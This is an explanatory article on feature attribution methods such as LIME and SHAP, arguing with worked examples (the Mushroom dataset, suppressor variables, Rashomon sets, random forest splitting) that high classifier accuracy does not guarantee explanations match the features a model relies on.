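# Why high classifier accuracy does not guarantee that explanations reflect the features a model uses

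## Accuracy, explanations and what an explanation is compared with

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as emails to "spam" and "not spam". Machine-learning classifiers learn to do this from examples whose categories are already known. The most accurate ones often combine so many small calculations that nobody can tell from them why a case was assigned to its category. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which report how much each piece of information about the case counted toward the result. A classifier can be right almost every time even when such an explanation misidentifies the information the classifier used.

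The problem arises even with a small, widely used dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) contains 8,124 hypothetical samples from 23 species, drawn from an Audubon Society field guide. Each sample has 22 features, the recorded properties that a classifier receives as input, such as cap shape, odor, gill size and habitat. Each also has a label, edible or poisonous, which the classifier should predict. One poisonous sample has a scaly white convex cap, brown gills and a foul odor, and grows in urban areas.

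Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, trained a random forest, a common type of classifier, on 80% of these samples and tested it on the other 20%. It reached 0.98 on a measure called AUC, whose maximum is 1. They then applied two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms. The methods ranked different features first for 1,527 of them, or 39%, and differed on the top two features for 2,744, or 70%. Five years later, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, described such disagreement as routine.

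Neither the forest's score nor the mushroom data provide a way to choose between LIME and SHAP. The documentation file, *Mushroom Database* (1987), includes short rules that Wlodzislaw Duch and colleagues later extracted from the samples. One rule uses only odor, and classifies a mushroom as poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no odor. It classifies 98.52% of the samples correctly and misses 120 poisonous ones. Also classifying mushrooms with a green spore print as poisonous reduces the misses to 48, and a set of rules that uses six features classifies every sample correctly.

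Odor is not a reliable standard for grading LIME and SHAP, because slightly more complicated rules that use features such as gill size or stalk surface also work, and a rule that fits the samples does not show how a particular forest classifies them. The labels also don't reflect known toxicity alone, since the compilers grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones.

### Scores and attributions

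Test accuracy is the share of unseen examples, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, that a classifier labels correctly. Most classifiers give each case a score, say 0.9 for a mushroom that is probably poisonous, and then apply a cutoff to get a label. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.98, the forest gives the higher score to the poisonous mushroom in about 98 of 100 random pairs of one poisonous and one edible mushroom, compared with about 50 for random scores.

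A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each of which works like a flowchart of questions about the features. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training data and, as *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes, each question is chosen from a random subset of the features.

LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its importance. A local attribution explains one prediction, while a global attribution gives one set of numbers for the whole model. The two can differ a lot without contradicting each other. In Duch's rules, the green spore print corrects the classification of only 72 of 8,124 samples, so it would rank low in a global attribution of those rules, even though it determines the classification of those 72 mushrooms.

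*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. The linear model's weights serve as the attribution.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who took over the Shapley value from game theory. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how far the expected output moves as each feature comes in. Because the order matters, it averages over all orders:

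$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $R$ is one order of the features, $S^R$ is the set of features before feature $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. In an invented example, a forest's average score for "poisonous" is 0.48. Odor alone raises it to 0.90, spore color alone to 0.60, and both together to 0.95. Odor therefore adds 0.42 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.385. Spore color's is 0.085, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.47.

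Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression would return Shapley values if it used one particular weighting of the altered inputs, a squared loss and no penalty for complexity. LIME's usual settings are different, so LIME and SHAP can rank the features of the same forest differently even when both programs run as designed.

### From the data to the explanation

A generating process determines the features and labels in the data. Training on these data produces a model, and an explanation method then produces an attribution from the model. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, call this the "Data→Model→FIM pipeline", where FIM stands for feature importance method. An attribution can fail to match the generating process for two reasons. The model may predict well with features other than those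 that generated the labels, and the explanation may misrepresent the model.

An explanation can be compared with the model or with the process that generated the data. It is faithful if it correctly reports which features the model's output depends on, whether or not the model is right to use them. It is true to the data if it matches the features' roles in the generating process. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) also distinguishes between a "ground truth" for the process behind the data and one for the model's behavior.

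An artificial version of the mushroom data illustrates the possible combinations. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous exactly when its odor is foul. Spore color plays no part in this rule, but it follows odor in 99 mushrooms out of 100. A forest can then label new mushrooms almost perfectly from either feature alone. A real forest would mix the two, but assume for simplicity that this one uses only one.

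| | True to the data | Not true to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The forest uses odor, and the explanation ranks odor first. | The forest uses spore color, and the explanation ranks spore color first. |
| Not faithful | The forest uses spore color, but the explanation ranks odor first. | The forest uses odor, but the explanation ranks spore color first. |

Ribeiro and colleagues' own paper contains a well-known case of an apparently faithful explanation that exposes a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. When the researchers removed many of the features that do not carry over to other texts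 and retrained the classifier, its accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages and fell to 88.6% on held-out posts. This is decent, though indirect, evidence that the classifier had been using such words and that LIME's explanation correctly included them.

Conversely, an explanation can, by design, assign importance to a feature the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. SHAP with interventional Shapley values, which break the correlations between features before measuring their effects, gave body mass index no importance. SHAP with observational Shapley values, which keep those correlations, wrongly gave it importance because it correlates with features the model does use.

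It is harder to check whether the explanation is true to the data, since nobody knows the full process that generates human mortality. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a rule they wrote themselves. They took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. Then they trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Observational Shapley values ranked more of those 40 genes near the top than interventional Shapley values did.

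Chen and colleagues conclude that what an explanation should be compared with depends on its purpose. A biologist looking for genes to test cares about the underlying process, and the particular model hardly matters. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so only the bank's model matters. In their loan experiment, resetting an applicant's features to average values lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the order came from interventional Shapley values than when it came from observational ones. Their conclusion seems right, and it means that we can't judge whether an explanation is correct until we specify what it is supposed to describe. An explanation of which features a model uses should be judged by its faithfulness to that model.

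Conti and colleagues found both mixed cases in one experiment with a random forest and LIME. They generated data with three informative features and seven redundant ones, made by combining the informative features with an adjustable amount of noise. At low noise, LIME's explanations agreed much better with the forest's feature ranking than with the three informative features. At intermediate noise levels, they agreed better with the informative features than with the forest's ranking.

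### What accuracy measures

For $n$ test examples with inputs $x_i$ and true labels $y_i$, the test accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The formula compares the classifier's labels with the true labels. How $f$ arrives at a label does not enter into it, and the explanation does not appear at all. Someone could shuffle the numbers in every attribution and the accuracy would stay exactly the same. AUC uses scores in place of labels and is blind in the same way. In the artificial mushroom data, a forest that uses odor would score 100% and one that uses spore color about 99%, so all four cells of the table go with near-perfect accuracy.

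Explanations of the same accurate model can diverge. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with three features, and its precision and recall were both 0.98. To find out what the network depended on, they lowered each feature by one small step and recorded the change in output. They then scored six explanation methods on how closely their explanations matched these measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. The plain gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each feature, scored highest at 0.98, and LIME scored lowest at 0.56.

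The ranking deserves some caution because a single small step is nearly what a gradient measures, whereas LIME was set to replace features with zero, often a much bigger change. But all six methods explained the same network, so no one could have predicted from its accuracy which methods would match the measurements.

### Why a mismatch does not locate the fault

With artificial data, researchers know the generating process and can check an explanation against it directly. Suppose they do this with the artificial mushrooms, where the rule uses odor, and find that the explanation ranks spore color first. Either the forest uses spore color and the explanation reports it correctly, or the forest uses odor and the explanation is mistaken. These are the two cells in the table's right-hand column, and researchers can't tell them apart from this comparison. Agreement with the rule is ambiguous too,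 because an explanation that ranks odor first may be describing the forest correctly, or it may be wrong about a forest that uses spore color.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem, since a poor result could be due to either the explanation or the model. In one of the paper's examples, the generator of an artificial data set made of clusters of points marks one feature as irrelevant for a certain cluster. A neural network trained on the data nevertheless uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbor. A faithful explanation of the network would therefore score poorly.

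A mismatch may not be a fault when a local explanation is compared with a global rule. Conti and colleagues trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and assumed that sex and ticket class should matter most. SHAP ranked those two features highest for 23 of 50 passengers. For the other 27, at least one other feature ranked in the top two. The forest may have relied more on another feature, such as age, for some of those passengers.

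Selbæk and Hammer make the two comparisons separately. They turn each explanation into a small predictor by adding up the effects it assigns to the features, then measure how well this predictor reproduces the real outcomes and how well it reproduces the model's outputs. The score against the model's outputs is evidence about faithfulness. The score against the real outcomes is weaker evidence about the process that generated the data than it may seem, because an explanation based on spore color would also predict poison in 99 cases out of 100.

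To tell with confidence whether the model or the explanation is at fault, one needs to know which features the model uses without relying on the explanation being tested. Akhavan Rahnama favors testing explanation methods on models simple enough to read, such as logistic regression, where the weights and feature values show what each feature contributes. If an explanation disagrees with those contributions, the explanation is wrong. But, as Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges, people want explanations for models they cannot read, and a method that works on logistic regression may still fail on a forest of several hundred trees.

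## What test accuracy shows about the features a model uses

A model's test accuracy is some evidence about which features it uses, even when nobody can interpret the model directly. Suppose no classifier could label more than 80% of mushrooms correctly without knowing their odor. A random forest that labels 95% correctly must then be using odor, regardless of what LIME or SHAP reports. Accuracy is weaker evidence when other features can partly replace odor, and if they can replace it completely, high accuracy is no evidence that the forest uses it.

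### The accuracy bound

Call the feature in question $F$, the other features $R$ and the true label $Y$. A model $f$ labels each case from $F$ and $R$, and its accuracy is $A = P(f(F,R)=Y)$. Let $a$ be the best accuracy that any classifier could reach without $F$:

$$a = \max_g P(g(R)=Y)$$

Now replace $F$ in every test example with a random value $F'$ that carries no information about the label beyond what $R$ already provides. Taking the value from another example, chosen at random, is enough. The output $f(F',R)$ then depends only on $R$ and chance, as if the model looked at $R$ and rolled a die. The die cannot help. For any given $R$, the best guess is the most probable label, and a random choice will sometimes land on a worse one. The accuracy with $F'$ is therefore at most $a$, so the replacement costs the model at least $A-a$. Since a model can lose accuracy only where its prediction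 changes,

$$P\left(f(F',R)\neq f(F,R)\right) \ge A-a$$

If $A$ is greater than $a$, the model must depend on $F$. In the example, replacing odor must change at least 15% of the forest's predictions. The same reasoning works for a group of features, and for AUC if one counts the pairs of positive and negative examples whose order changes.

The bound is a minimum, so the model may depend on the feature much more. It is also hard to calculate, since nobody knows $a$ for most real data. The usual substitute is to remove the feature, train a second model and compare the accuracy of the two. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study this method, commonly called Leave-One-Covariate-Out (LOCO), using explained variance instead of accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*,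 object that comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

They are right, but the comparison is still useful if the second model is close to the best possible one. The gap in accuracy is then a minimum for how often the first model's predictions must change. If the second model is poor, perhaps because it had too little training data, its accuracy is well below $a$ and the gap is too large to serve as a minimum.

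### A feature that carries the label alone

The argument is strongest when the other features are useless. Suppose half of all mushrooms are poisonous, whether a mushroom is poisonous depends only on its odor, and the other features are unrelated to odor, poison and each other. Without odor, a classifier can only guess, so $a$ is 50%. If a forest reaches 98%, giving each mushroom the odor of another one must change at least 48% of its predictions.

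Cap shape can have little effect on this forest's predictions. It is independent of the other features and the label, so swapping cap shapes between mushrooms leaves the data's distribution unchanged, and the forest is still right 98% of the time. Its predictions before and after the swap are each wrong in 2% of cases, so they can differ in at most 4%. We can therefore tell, without inspecting the forest, that a global explanation is wrong if it ranks cap shape above odor.

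High accuracy guarantees less about the features a model uses when one class is much more common than the other. If only 5% of mushrooms were poisonous, a classifier could call them all edible and be right 95% of the time. An accuracy of 98% would then guarantee only that at least 3% of predictions depend on odor. The real mushroom data are nearly balanced, so calling every mushroom edible would be right only about 52% of the time.

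### Copies and near-copies

If the data also include a feature that always has the same value as odor, such as a second inspector's record of it, any classifier that uses odor could use the copy instead. The best accuracy without odor then equals the best accuracy with it, and no forest can exceed $a$. Even a perfect score is no evidence that the forest uses odor rather than the copy. It is still strong evidence that the forest uses at least one of the two, because a classifier with neither could only guess.

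*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of this problem. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns $x_1$. When both features are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Interventional Shapley values attribute the whole 0.5 to $x_1$, while observational Shapley values attribute 0.25 to each feature, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

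A model that returned $x_2$ would behave identically on all data that occur. Only an input like (1, 0), in which the copies disagree, can distinguish the two models. Researchers dispute whether such inputs are legitimate. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional approach for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in real data. When two features are exact copies, changing only one of them always produces such an input. A realistic replacement for odor would have to match the second inspector's record, so it would always equal the old value.

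Real features are seldom exact copies of each other. In the artificial mushroom data, where spore color nearly always follows odor, $a$ for odor is 99%. A forest that scores 100% must use odor, but the bound guarantees only that replacing odor changes at least 1% of its predictions. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for how importance shrinks in a linear model with two normally distributed features. If their correlation is $\rho$, the importance of one feature given the other is proportional to $1-\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 19% of what it would be if the features were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 it is about 2%.

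König and colleagues found the same pattern when predicting the quality scores of 6,496 wines from ten physical and chemical measurements. Citric acid was among the best predictors on its own, but its LOCO score made it seem irrelevant because most of its information was also available from volatile acidity.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) holds that whether a low score for a redundant feature is a mistake depends on the purpose of the measure, which seems right. Someone deciding which laboratory tests to drop should want a redundant test to score low. But a low LOCO score for citric acid is not evidence that a particular model ignores it.

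### A feature that helps without predicting anything

A feature can also be necessary for high accuracy while carrying no information about the label by itself. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature. Let $z$ and $d$ be independent random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $z$, but the classifier sees only

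$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $x_1$ is a noisy measurement of $z$, and $x_2$ measures the noise.

With $x_1$ alone, a classifier's best guess is that $z$ has the same sign as $x_1$. This guess is wrong when $d$ has the opposite sign to $z$ and is larger in size. If we plot $z$ against $d$, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the guess is wrong in 90 of the 360 degrees, so its accuracy is 75%. With both features, the classifier can compute $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and reach 100%. With $x_2$ alone, it gets 50% because $x_2$ is independent of the label.

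For $x_2$, $a$ is 75%, so replacing $x_2$ must change at least 25% of any perfect model's predictions. The model that computes $x_1-x_2$ changes about 30% of its predictions when the new value comes from a random other example. It changes 33% when the new value comes only from values that realistically occur with the given $x_1$, so the objection about impossible inputs fails here.

Suppressors are probably common in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

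Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, put numbers on a similar case. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this model 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it. But take a glucose reading of 133. After an average breakfast, with $C=60$, the probability of diabetes is about 50%. After a large one, with $C=100$, it is below 1%, because the food accounts for the reading. After a small one, with $C=20$, it is above 99%.

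### Whether a suppressor should get credit

Haufe and colleagues count importance given to a suppressor as an error. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that a method give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. LIME and SHAP violate this requirement, and so does reading the weights of a linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which Haufe co-wrote, illustrates the linear case with the same $x_1$ and $x_2$. The weights of the perfect solution are 1 and −1, which suggests that the two features contribute equally.

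The argument rests on what people do with explanations. A doctor who sees that a model gives weight to an irrelevant feature may reject a good model. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that it favors one sex, when it may be using sex to remove a bias from another feature. A scientist may investigate a gene that has no connection with the disease. A patient may infer from a diabetes model that skipping breakfast affects whether they are diabetic, which it does not. Each of them takes a statement about the model as a statement about the world, and that inference fails when the feature is a suppressor.

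Janzing and colleagues instead treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how the features are related in the world. By this standard $x_2$ deserves credit, because changing it changes the output. Chen and colleagues likewise hold that in most applications explanations should be true to the model. Both papers appeared before *Explainable AI needs formalization*, so neither is a reply to it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* counts a feature as important if the model performs worse without it. $x_2$ also meets this criterion, because accuracy falls by 25 points in its absence.

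Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. Haufe and colleagues discuss an example in which the label is exactly $x_1 + x_2$ and the model adds the two features. They argue that the model does not respond to interventions on $x_2$. This is true if $x_2$ changes in the world, because $x_1$ then moves in the opposite direction and cancels the change. But if someone edits $x_2$ in the model's input and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output moves by the full amount of the edit. Janzing and colleagues separate these cases by distinguishing an object's true features from the values entered into the algorithm.

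A faithful explanation must assign $x_2$ some importance. Haufe's collaborators do not seem to deny that models use suppressors. In slides on related work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe suppressors as uninformative about the target "but used by model". Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so they can delete the rest. If this developer deleted $x_2$ because it has no association with the label, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

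Haufe and colleagues are right that such an explanation is easy to misread, and that a list of importance scores does not show why the model needs a feature. But their requirement is too strict as a test of faithfulness, and it even excludes some features that determine the label. If two fair coins are tossed and the label is 1 when exactly one lands heads, neither coin alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe accept for this reason that looking at features one at a time is not enough. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) had already used a looser version, which also allows features connected to the label by construction.

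König and colleagues give the example of an exam where doing the homework adds four points to a student's mark and attending a review session adds two. Students who did the homework tend to skip the session, so those who attend and those who don't both gain an average of three points. Someone comparing these averages would conclude that the session is useless, even though it adds two points for every student who attends.

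In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. In some images the noise was smooth, so pixels outside a shape provided information about the noise inside it and could act as suppressors. On the simplest task, the classifiers reached 99.9% to 100% accuracy with smooth noise but only 88% to 90% with unsmoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smooth images. This is consistent with the classifiers having learned to use those outside pixels to cancel the noise.

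The researchers scored 16 explanation methods mainly on whether they assigned importance to pixels inside the shapes, and many did no better than random scores or a simple edge detector. The scoring allowed for models that use only some of a shape's pixels. But an explanation would lose points for correctly reporting that a model uses pixels outside the shapes to cancel noise, so a low score does not show that the method misreported the features the model uses.

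Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, which retain a suppressor's information without giving the suppressor credit for it. These values measure what a feature reveals about the label when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. Calculating them requires knowing which variables cause which. In the diabetes example, breakfast gets a value of zero, and its contribution goes to the glucose reading, which breakfast helps to interpret.

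An explanation that gives breakfast zero is clearly better for a doctor who wants to know what indicates diabetes than ordinary observational Shapley values, which make a big breakfast seem to protect against the disease. But it can hide a problem from someone checking the model. If a nurse enters a breakfast of 60 as 100 for a patient with a glucose reading of 133, the model's estimate drops from about 50% to below 1%, and the explanation would not reveal the mistake because it still gives breakfast zero.

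### Many models with the same accuracy

Models that use different features can be equally accurate, for example when one feature is a copy of another. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. It can occur even when the features are uncorrelated.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives an example with three independent coin tosses, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, as inputs to a classifier. A fourth toss, which is not an input to the classifier, determines whether the label is 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ or when $X_1$ and $X_3$ differ. The best possible accuracy is 75%, because the label is certain when $X_2$ and $X_3$ agree and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they disagree. A model that compares $X_1$ with $X_2$ reaches 75%, and so does one that compares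 $X_1$ with $X_3$. In total, 16 different classifiers reach this accuracy, since either answer is equally good for four of the eight inputs.

Without $X_1$, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, so all 16 of these classifiers must use it. Without $X_2$, the best possible accuracy is still 75%, and the same is true without $X_3$. A classifier with 75% accuracy therefore may or may not use $X_2$, but it must use at least one of $X_2$ and $X_3$.

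Fisher and colleagues turned Breiman's idea into a definition. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\left\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z)+\epsilon\right\}$$

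Here $Z$ is a random example with its label, and $L$ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the expected loss is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. A small change in the tolerance $\epsilon$ can change which models are included. In the artificial mushroom data, with the perfect odor rule as the reference, a tolerance of one percentage point includes the forest that uses only spore color, but a tolerance of half a point excludes it.

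To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues compare its normal loss with its loss after the feature's values have been switched between examples:

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

An $MR$ of 1 means that switching makes no difference to the loss, and an $MR$ of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest $MR$ within the Rashomon set. If the highest value is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and if the lowest is high, every good model relies on it.

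In the coin example with zero tolerance, switching the values of $X_1$ raises the error rate of all 16 classifiers from 25% to 50%, so their reliance on $X_1$ is exactly 2 and the range is a single point. Reliance on $X_2$ ranges from 1, for the model that compares $X_1$ with $X_3$, to 2, for the model that compares $X_1$ with $X_2$.

The accuracy bound gives a minimum for this range. Switching a feature's values leaves a model with an error rate of at least $1-a$, and each model in the Rashomon set has an error rate of at most $1-A_{\text{ref}}+\epsilon$, where $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the reference model. As long as that limit is above zero, any model in the set that makes errors satisfies

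$$MR(f) \ge \frac{1-a}{1-A_{\text{ref}}+\epsilon}$$

For $X_1$ this gives 0.5/0.25, or 2, which is the exact value. For $X_2$ it gives 1, and so guarantees nothing.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, but they had its scores for people in Broward County, Florida, so they examined how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting those scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. As they acknowledge, this conclusion assumes that at least one of the models that predict the scores well relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

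A wide range is a reason not to draw conclusions about the data from a single model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found that almost equally accurate models can have markedly different explanations. But the range does not show where a particular forest falls within it. Two equally accurate forests can have different explanations, each faithful to its own forest.

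### Shortcut features

The accuracy bound applies to one distribution of data, and both $A$ and $a$ can change when the data come from another. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training and test data through a correlation that does not hold elsewhere. The words "Posting" and "Host" in the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues are probably examples. Haufe and colleagues describe one common source of such correlations, a confounder that influences both the features and the label. They mention an image dataset in which a watermark was a sign of such a correlation.

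Suppose the artificial mushrooms all come from one region, and that elsewhere spore color is unrelated to odor. In a new region where half of the mushrooms are poisonous, the accuracy of the forest that uses spore color falls from 99% to 50%, while the forest that uses odor stays at 100%. This drop is hard to predict from test accuracy in the first region, where the forests differ by only one percentage point. On a test set of 100 mushrooms from that region, there is a 37% chance that both forests get the same score.

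Suppressors can fail in the same way. The model that computes $x_1-x_2$ is perfect only as long as $x_2$ measures the noise in $x_1$. If $x_2$ starts to measure unrelated noise of the same size, the model's accuracy falls to about 70%, below the 75% that a model could reach without $x_2$. An explanation that left out $x_2$ because it isn't associated with the label would omit the feature that caused the failure.

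Testing on a different distribution can also make accuracy more informative. Where spore color is unrelated to odor, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy without using odor, so a forest that scores 98% there must be using it. The same score in the first region would be no evidence that the forest uses odor. This inference requires knowing which correlations the new data remove. The newsgroup classifier's poor accuracy on web pages shows that it depended on something web pages lack, but doesn't show that this was "Posting" or "Host", because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many other ways.

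## Which features a random forest uses

When several features could support the same accuracy, training determines which of them a random forest relies on. At each split, the training program randomly selects candidate features and chooses the one that best separates the labels at that point, whether or not it is part of the process that generated the data.

### How training works

Each tree's random sample is a bootstrap sample, which the program makes by drawing examples from the training set with replacement until the sample is as large as the training set. Some examples appear in the sample several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.

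All the examples in the sample start in a single group, or node. The program picks a few features at random as candidates, often about the square root of the total. It then looks for the yes-or-no question about one of them that best separates the labels, and uses that question to split the node in two. It repeats this in each new node, with a new random set of candidates, and stops splitting a node when it contains only one label or is too small to divide.

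Most forests for classification measure separation with the Gini index. If a share $p$ of the examples in node $t$ is poisonous, then

$$G(t) = 2p(1-p)$$

This is the probability that two random draws from the node have different labels. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a node with a single label. If a question sends $n_L$ of the node's $n_t$ examples to the left node $L$ and $n_R$ to the right node $R$, it reduces the index by

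$$\Delta G(t) = G(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}G(L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}G(R)$$

In an invented example, a node has 100 mushrooms, 50 of them poisonous, so $G$ is 0.5. A question about gill size splits it into a node of 60 mushrooms, 45 of them poisonous, and a node of 40, 5 of them poisonous. Their Gini indices are 0.375 and about 0.219, and the weighted average is 0.3125, so the decrease is 0.1875. A question about habitat gives two nodes of 50, with 30 and 20 poisonous mushrooms, and a decrease of 0.02. The program therefore splits on gill size. It can't split on odor here unless odor is among the candidates, even if odor would separate the labels perfectly.

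In the original method, each tree sends a new mushroom down to a final node and votes for the majority label there, and the forest chooses the label with the most votes. The software library scikit-learn, which grows 100 trees by default, instead averages the label shares in the final nodes, according to its user guide. The two methods agree in the examples below because every final node contains a single label.

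### Eight copies of one feature

Suppose the label equals a feature $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the data also include seven exact copies, $x_2$ to $x_8$. Each tree needs only one split. All the candidate features the program draws for that split reduce the Gini index from 0.5 to 0, so if it breaks ties at random, each feature is used in about one eighth of the trees, or about 100 trees in a forest of 800.

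This forest is 100% accurate. If all eight features are 1 and only $x_1$ is changed to 0, the trees that use $x_1$ switch their votes, and the predicted probability of label 1 falls from 1 to 0.875. The predicted label stays the same, and reversing it would require changing five of the eight features. An explanation that gave $x_1$ all the credit would correctly describe how the labels were generated but not how the forest predicts them. Interventional Shapley values correctly give each feature 0.0625, one eighth of the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.5.

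The even division depends on how the program breaks ties. If it drew two candidate features per split and always chose the one listed first, $x_1$ would be in a quarter of the trees and $x_8$ in none. With all eight features as candidates, every tree would use $x_1$. *Null importance* (2026) similarly notes that the division of credit between two identical features can depend on the tree-building procedure rather than on the data.

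Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 1,000 examples with two perfectly correlated features, only the first of which determined the label. A single decision tree and a random forest both reached 100% accuracy, but the tree's importance scores were 1 and 0, while the forest's were 0.49 and 0.51. When the two features were uncorrelated, the forest was still 100% accurate, but the irrelevant feature received 0.16 of the importance. This is probably because, with only two features, the program considered one randomly chosen feature at each split, so some trees had to split on the irrelevant one.

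Models don't always use nearly identical features equally. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that models trained on two such features relied mainly on one of them, and attributes the resulting difference between explanation and data to the model rather than the explanation method. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, describe a mechanism that can produce this, which they call masking. When several features are candidates for a split, one that is always slightly worse than another may never be chosen. If $x_2$ to $x_8$ were slightly noisy copies of $x_1$, then $x_1$ would be chosen for the first split in a quarter of the trees with two candidates per split, and in all of them with eight.

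### A redundant feature that beats the true ones

A forest may also use a redundant feature more than the features that generated the label. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let the label be the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. The data also include $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$.

Each split compares one feature with a threshold. If we plot $x_1$ against $x_2$, the boundary between the labels is a diagonal line, but splits on these two features can only cut vertically or horizontally. The best first split on either feature, at zero, produces two sides where 75% of the points share a label, which reduces the Gini index by 0.125. A split on $x_3$ at zero separates the labels completely and reduces the index by 0.5.

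Without $x_3$, a tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A staircase with 25 equal steps takes 49 splits and classifies 99% of examples correctly. Reaching 99.9% the same way takes 499 splits.

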